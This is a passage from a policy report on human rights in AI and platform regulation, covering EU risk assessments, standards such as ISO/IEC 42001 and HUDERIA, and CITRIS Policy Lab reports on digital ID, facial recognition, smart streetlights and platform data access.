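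Platforms must publish their assessments and audit reports, although they can remove confidential information. This disclosure rule is much stronger than the one in Article 27 of the AI Act. The first reports came out in late 2024. But the assessments only have to cover risks within the EU, so a platform would not have to assess what its algorithm was doing in a country like Myanmar. Nonnecke and Dawson had suggested that regulators base their guidance on the Universal Declaration and the UN Guiding Principles, partly because platforms operate worldwide.

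These assessments now also matter for AI regulation. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the Digital Omnibus makes the platform's risk assessment and audit the first step in examining the system. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the AI Act, can still investigate. If the platform's assessment treats human rights narrowly, the examination of its AI will start with the same limitation.

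### Standards and certificates

Nonnecke and Dawson were cautious about certification because it can create "false trust". They pointed to American companies that had made deceptive claims about certified organic products. An AI certificate might cover a system's data and model, or only the company's procedures, and a customer may not know the difference. Companies that certify themselves have a conflict of interest. Independent certification is more rigorous but can be extremely expensive, and qualified assessors for complex AI systems are hard to find. Even a careful assessor can approve a system that fails the criteria or reject one that meets them.

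ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that was still a proposal when the paper was written, came out in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including its policies and how it assigns responsibility. Organisations that follow it must assess the possible consequences of their AI systems for individuals, groups and society, but they do not have to measure those consequences against human rights law. Certification is evidence that a company has certain procedures and follows them, though a buyer could easily mistake it for proof that a particular product is fair or lawful.

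European standards are more explicit about rights. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026) describes EN 18228, a newly developed standard that turns Article 9 into a procedure for identifying, assessing and controlling risks, including those to fundamental rights. This covers much of the second recommendation. Because the standard is based on Article 9, it may also leave out risks that a provider cannot reduce through design or technical information. A standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal.

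The AI Act calls for balanced representation and effective participation of all stakeholders when these standards are written. Nonnecke and Dawson also wanted practical help, such as travel subsidies. A small human rights group gains little from the right to join a technical committee if it cannot afford to send anyone to the meetings.

Nonnecke and Dawson's last recommendation was mainly to coordinate research spending with work on standards. Two measures in the Digital Omnibus are indirectly related. One requires every EU country to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop and test AI under official supervision, by 2 August 2027. The other lets more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Both could help the tools that Nonnecke and Dawson wanted to encourage, but neither provides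 the coordination they recommended.

### A method for assessing human rights risks

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has since completed the assessment model it postponed in 2021. In November 2024, its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the model, called HUDERIA, for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An organisation using it first studies the system and its setting to decide how much scrutiny is necessary. It consults the people who might be affected, assesses how the system could harm their rights, and plans how to prevent or reduce the harm and provide a remedy. It repeats the review as the system or its surroundings change.

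HUDERIA does much of what the fifth recommendation called for, including linking a system's technical features to their effects on people. But it is voluntary, so its practical importance in the EU may depend on how much of it the Commission includes in the Article 27 template.

ENNHRI particularly wants the template to include HUDERIA's "zero questions", which come before any discussion of safeguards. The deployer would ask whether AI is the most appropriate solution, whether it has considered non-automated alternatives, and what would happen if it did not use the system. Article 27 requires none of these questions. As an example of their value, ENNHRI cites a human rights assessment in Rotterdam, which concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system because of doubts that it could be transparent and lawful enough. This is the kind of result Nonnecke and Dawson had in mind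 when they wrote that an assessment should be able to end a project, though one case cannot show how often it happens.

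## Where does human rights language appear in the CITRIS Policy Lab's projects?

Human rights language is common in the CITRIS Policy Lab's work on identification and surveillance, rare in its work on social media, and absent from many of its other projects. The lab's summaries of its reports on broadband access, the health effects of wildfires and the University of California's use of AI don't mention human rights. Its summaries of studies on AI in cities and public services refer to inclusion or equity instead.

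Nonnecke probably adopted human rights language before her time at Harvard. It appears in her earlier Constellation Research biography, and in September 2019, the year the Harvard fellowship programme began, the lab published two reports with "human rights" in their titles.

In the 2019 reports she judged the conduct of governments, but her 2021 paper with Dawson is largely about companies and relies on the UN Guiding Principles. The Carr Center's interest in business may have encouraged this shift, but so may Dawson, or Taraaz, the lab's partner in its 2021 student fellowship.

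### National digital identity systems

About a billion people have no formal identification, and governments are introducing digital systems partly to reach them. *Responsible Digital ID* (Nonnecke, Ruhrmann and Sampson Geroski, 2019) examines how the rules for handling data in these systems affect civil and political rights. Nonnecke's co-authors, Henriette Ruhrmann and Andreas Sampson Geroski, were master's students in public policy at Berkeley.

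They began with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds the states that join it, and focused on liberty, personal security, fair procedure, privacy and non-discrimination. They then wrote 15 criteria, five each for data protection, political participation and the inclusion of different ethnic groups.

The right to privacy, for example, led to a criterion about whether police need a judge's permission to search the database. Officers in Canada and the United States have used government databases to look up former partners and people they found attractive. The right to political participation led to a criterion about whether parties can use the records to target voters, and the right to equal treatment led to one about whether every group can register.

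Nonnecke and her students chose four countries with different political systems and some regional influence. The table gives their main findings, as of 2019.

| Country | Data protection | Political participation | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Federal security services can search a linked biometric database without requesting access | No evidence that parties can use the system, but people can ask how the state uses their data free of charge only once every six months | Enrolment is voluntary and nobody has to disclose their ethnicity, but it requires a mobile device and internet access |
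| Estonia | People have a legal right to inspect and correct their records, and software encrypts and tracks data exchanges | Officials remove personal data from online votes before decrypting them | Foreigners can become "e-residents"; for Estonians, enrolment is practically compulsory |
| Kenya | A court excluded DNA and GPS coordinates, but parliament had not passed a general data protection law | The government launched the system without public consultation; parties have no access | Somali, Nubian and other minorities struggle to get the documents they need to register |
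| China | Judicial officers can obtain surveillance data without a court order | The Communist Party uses surveillance to track political activity | The ID card is compulsory, and the state collects extra data on Uighurs, including DNA |

Kenya is the most useful case because people there used their rights to change the system. In February 2019, a Nubian organisation and two human rights commissions sued to stop the system's rollout. By April, the High Court had temporarily barred the government from making registration compulsory or a condition of public services. The victory was fragile, since a bill introduced that July would have made registration necessary for medical care and marriage certificates.

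The comparison is less systematic than its 15 criteria suggest. Nonnecke and her colleagues did not score the countries, and they applied the criteria unevenly. One criterion is protection against misidentification by facial recognition, but they don't discuss how accurate the technology is in Argentina, where it is used to confirm identity. Their section on inclusion in Estonia covers foreign e-residents but not the country's large Russian-speaking minority. They also count street cameras and DNA databases as parts of China's identity system, which makes that system difficult to compare with an Estonian ID card.

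They also wrongly described Article 1 of the Covenant as giving individuals a right to self-determination, when it gives that right to peoples. Nonnecke and Dawson later recommended human rights law for its clear definitions, but those definitions help only if the assessor understands them correctly. The error therefore supports their request for assessors with human rights expertise.

The 2019 recommendations include binding privacy law, police access limited to specific purposes, independent audits, and a way to object to data collection without losing services. Nonnecke and her students also wanted human rights reviews to continue throughout a system's life and to involve people outside government, two years before the Carr Center published her paper. The 2019 report also draws on Access Now's work on digital identity, so she was using that organisation's ideas before its edition of the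 paper appeared.

### Facial recognition

The other 2019 report, *Facing the Future*, is about police use of facial recognition. According to CITRIS, it was Ruhrmann's final project for her degree, so it is evidence of what the lab supported rather than of Nonnecke's own views. Ruhrmann assessed policy in the United Kingdom and the United States on privacy, non-discrimination and due process. She used published research, expert interviews and archives to divide each of these into measurable variables. Both countries are established democracies that say they protect civil liberties, so the comparison tests whether their rules protect them in practice.

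Ruhrmann concludes that governments need specific rules for facial recognition before violations reach a "slow-moving judicial process", according to Biometric Update's *CITRIS Policy Lab publishes digital ID and facial recognition reports*. Kenya's High Court acted within about two months, but only after three organisations had the will and the means to sue. Ruhrmann also called for more research on whether facial recognition helps to solve or prevent crime. If nobody knows whether the technology works, police will struggle to show that the loss of privacy is necessary and proportionate.

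### The Taraaz fellowship

The student fellowship's organisers say in Taraaz's *Announcing the Technology and Human Rights Fellow (NCF Alum Brie McLemore)* that the Universal Declaration should guide the design of technology, and they ask how the UN Guiding Principles can help people deploy it responsibly or campaign against it. CITRIS says the fellows chose their own projects and received feedback from the programme's directors. Both fellows finished their reports in December 2021, two months after the Carr Center published Nonnecke and Dawson's paper.

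Brie McLemore, a doctoral student in law and social policy, studied cities that install networked sensors. *When the Streetlights Come On* (McLemore, 2021) describes how San Diego began testing "smart" streetlights in 2015 to improve traffic, parking and energy use. The city did not hire the analysts it needed to interpret the data. In 2018 the police began using the camera footage regularly, under rules they had written themselves. They promised to use it only for "serious crimes", but never defined the term and also used the footage to investigate graffiti and illegal dumping. A journalist whom McLemore cites found that they used it most often to watch Black Lives Matter protests in summer 2020. The city eventually stopped collecting the other data but left the cameras on.

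Chicago consulted residents and published a privacy policy. But it held no forums in mostly Black neighbourhoods, although it installed the first lights in such areas, and it set no rules for police access. McLemore's six recommendations respond to failures like these:

- consult residents in every district
- hire independent auditors
- avoid keeping personal data unnecessarily
- give priority to marginalised groups
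- build consent into the technology
- employ staff who understand both the data and the communities

According to its original description, the project would help cities avoid violating human rights. But in the finished report, McLemore doubts that a "right to privacy" is a good way to challenge surveillance. She points out that states have often denied privacy to prisoners, immigrants and people on welfare, and that men have used privacy to hide violence at home. She therefore bases her recommendations on equity and justice and does not rely on legal action.

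A human rights lawyer could reply that unequal privacy is discrimination, which human rights law prohibits. That answers the objection in principle, but it would not have helped San Diego's residents much, because the city installed the cameras without public comment and people can't defend a right if they don't know it is being violated.

McLemore also gives a different account of Sidewalk Labs in Toronto, which Nonnecke and Dawson cited for its early HRIA. She attributes the project's end to public pressure, noting that more than 21,000 residents attended meetings or gave feedback. The company blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic, and neither explanation depends on the HRIA.

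Ifejesu Ogunleye, a master's student who had practised law in Nigeria, wrote *Artificial Intelligence for Economic Development in Nigeria* (2021). It looks mainly at how AI could help small farmers, diagnose illness where doctors are scarce and manage electricity supplies. Human rights appear in her chapter on ethics and in her recommendations, where she proposes human rights impact assessments for AI built for public use.

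Ogunleye would judge these systems against Nigeria's constitution and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The Charter protects communities as well as individuals, including a people's right to determine its own economic development. This choice partly addresses Nonnecke and Dawson's concern that assessments focused on individuals overlook collective rights. It also responds to the complaint, which Ogunleye takes seriously, that most AI ethics principles reflect Western values. Her proposal is closer to the Carr Center paper than any of the lab's other student work, although she takes her definition of an HRIA from the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

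Ogunleye also writes that the right to privacy must be balanced against a "right to be seen". In 2020 more than 100 million Nigerians had no identification, and people missing from official data may also miss out on services. She wants field workers to register people in villages. But she also warns that governments could use health or farming data to repress ethnic minorities or protesters. The safeguards in the 2019 digital identity report would be important for any such registration drive.

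### Guidance on high-consequence AI risks

In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework, guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. Organisations use its four functions to identify risks in context ("Map"), rate how trustworthy a system is ("Measure"), decide what to do about the risks ("Manage"), and assign responsibilities and set policies ("Govern"). The framework is voluntary, but insurers and courts may come to expect companies to use such guidance.

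While NIST was still drafting, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) proposed additions on risks that could be catastrophic for society. Nonnecke was the last of its four authors. Its human rights section lists her 2021 paper with Dawson among the relevant work, which is the clearest link between the Carr Center paper and the lab's later guidance.

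Barrett and colleagues turned the UN Guiding Principles into tasks for each function except Measure. Under Map, a company carries out human rights due diligence and works through questions based on the Universal Declaration. For Article 2, it asks whether biased data could lead to discrimination, for Article 12 whether anyone could use the system for surveillance, and for Articles 23 and 25 whether the system could displace workers and lower their standard of living. For Articles 20 and 21, the developer of the police face-matching system would ask about freedom of assembly, and so about people who avoid protests.

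Under Manage, the company acts on the harms it finds, tracks whether its response works, and gives people a way to complain and obtain a remedy. Under Govern, it tells others about severe risks and how it is addressing them. The guidance offers no specific measure of success for these steps, so a company could document that it had asked every question without showing that fewer people came to harm.

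In their guidance on catastrophic risk, Barrett and colleagues connect human rights to catastrophe by arguing that harms to individuals can accumulate into a disaster for society. One unfair job rejection would be a limited harm, but if most large employers screened applicants with tools built on the same biased model, the same people would be rejected almost everywhere. The guidance therefore lists bias that affects a large share of the population as a factor that can make a risk severe or catastrophic.

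Its rating scale, adapted from an older NIST publication, handles individual rights less well. The examples of "high" harm to individuals are death and life-threatening injury, while other significant harm is "moderate". An assessor who followed these examples closely could rate one person's wrongful imprisonment as moderate.

The guidance also proposed a separate profile, a version of the NIST framework for general-purpose AI such as large language models. The lab later published one, and CITRIS reported in January 2025 that Nonnecke had co-authored guidelines for developers of large-scale AI systems. The profile adapts NIST's approach to the problems that developers of the largest models face. The 2022 abstract named "identifying and mitigating human rights harms" as one of the guidance's main subjects, but the lab's summary of the profile does not mention human rights. The lab's emphasis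 changed in how it presents the work, though the detailed guidance could still include tasks that protect rights.

### Platform data and *Gonzalez v. Google*

Nonnecke's work on platforms is mainly about access to evidence. In February 2022 she published an article in *Science* with Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for changes to social media. According to CITRIS's *Nonnecke discusses demand for data transparency in Science article*, they argued that large platforms would not share enough data under codes of practice and that governments should legally require them to share more. They thought the most comprehensive proposals were the EU's Digital Services Act and a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

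Article 40 of the final Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms to study "systemic risks". The European Commission asked for advice on the details, and *Delegated Regulation on data access provided for in the Digital Services Act* (Nonnecke, Stray and colleagues, 2023) recommended four changes.

They wanted an independent body to help national regulators vet researchers and proposals, because regulators might lack expertise and platforms might otherwise influence the selection. They also wanted approved researchers to have continuing access to a broad set of data. Article 40 requires researchers to say in advance what they are looking for, which makes it hard to discover unsuspected risks.

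The third recommendation was to let outside auditors run experiments with the platforms. If heavy users of a recommendation system are depressed, the system may be harming them, or depressed people may use it more. An auditor could test which is true by changing the recommendations for some users and comparing the results, subject to the ethical rules for experiments on people. Finally, researchers would send their code to the platform, which would run it and return only aggregate results. This would protect users, since few universities can defend sensitive data against a determined attacker.

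Nonnecke and colleagues justify all this by the need to identify systemic risks and don't mention human rights. This is partly a difference in vocabulary, because the Act counts threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks. Still, the letter doesn't cover which rights researchers should study or whether human rights experts should help vet the researchers, questions that Nonnecke and Dawson might have raised.

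Researchers have been able to request internal data under the Commission's detailed rules since October 2025. A national regulator, rather than an independent body, vets applicants and sends the platform a request if it approves. Applicants must explain why their project needs the data, so open-ended exploration remains difficult.

Nonnecke took a position more favourable to platforms in *Gonzalez v. Google*, which the US Supreme Court heard in February 2023. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks, argued that Google should be liable because YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Nonnecke and other technologists asked the Court to apply that protection to recommendations as well. According to the CITRIS Policy Lab's summary, they argued that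 services would otherwise avoid new ways of helping people find content and limit speech for fear of lawsuits. In May 2023 the Court sent the case back without deciding how Section 230 applies to recommendations.

These positions are compatible because someone can want regulators and researchers to examine recommendation systems and still think lawsuits over individual recommendations would lead platforms to remove too much lawful speech. The letter's point about experiments even supports the brief's argument, since a court would have trouble deciding whether a recommendation caused an attack.

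They fit less well with the UN Guiding Principles, under which people harmed by a business should be able to get redress. Section 230 often ends a case before the plaintiff can demand internal documents, so it can deprive an injured person of compensation and evidence. Researchers' access may supply some of the evidence, but it does not give that person a claim.
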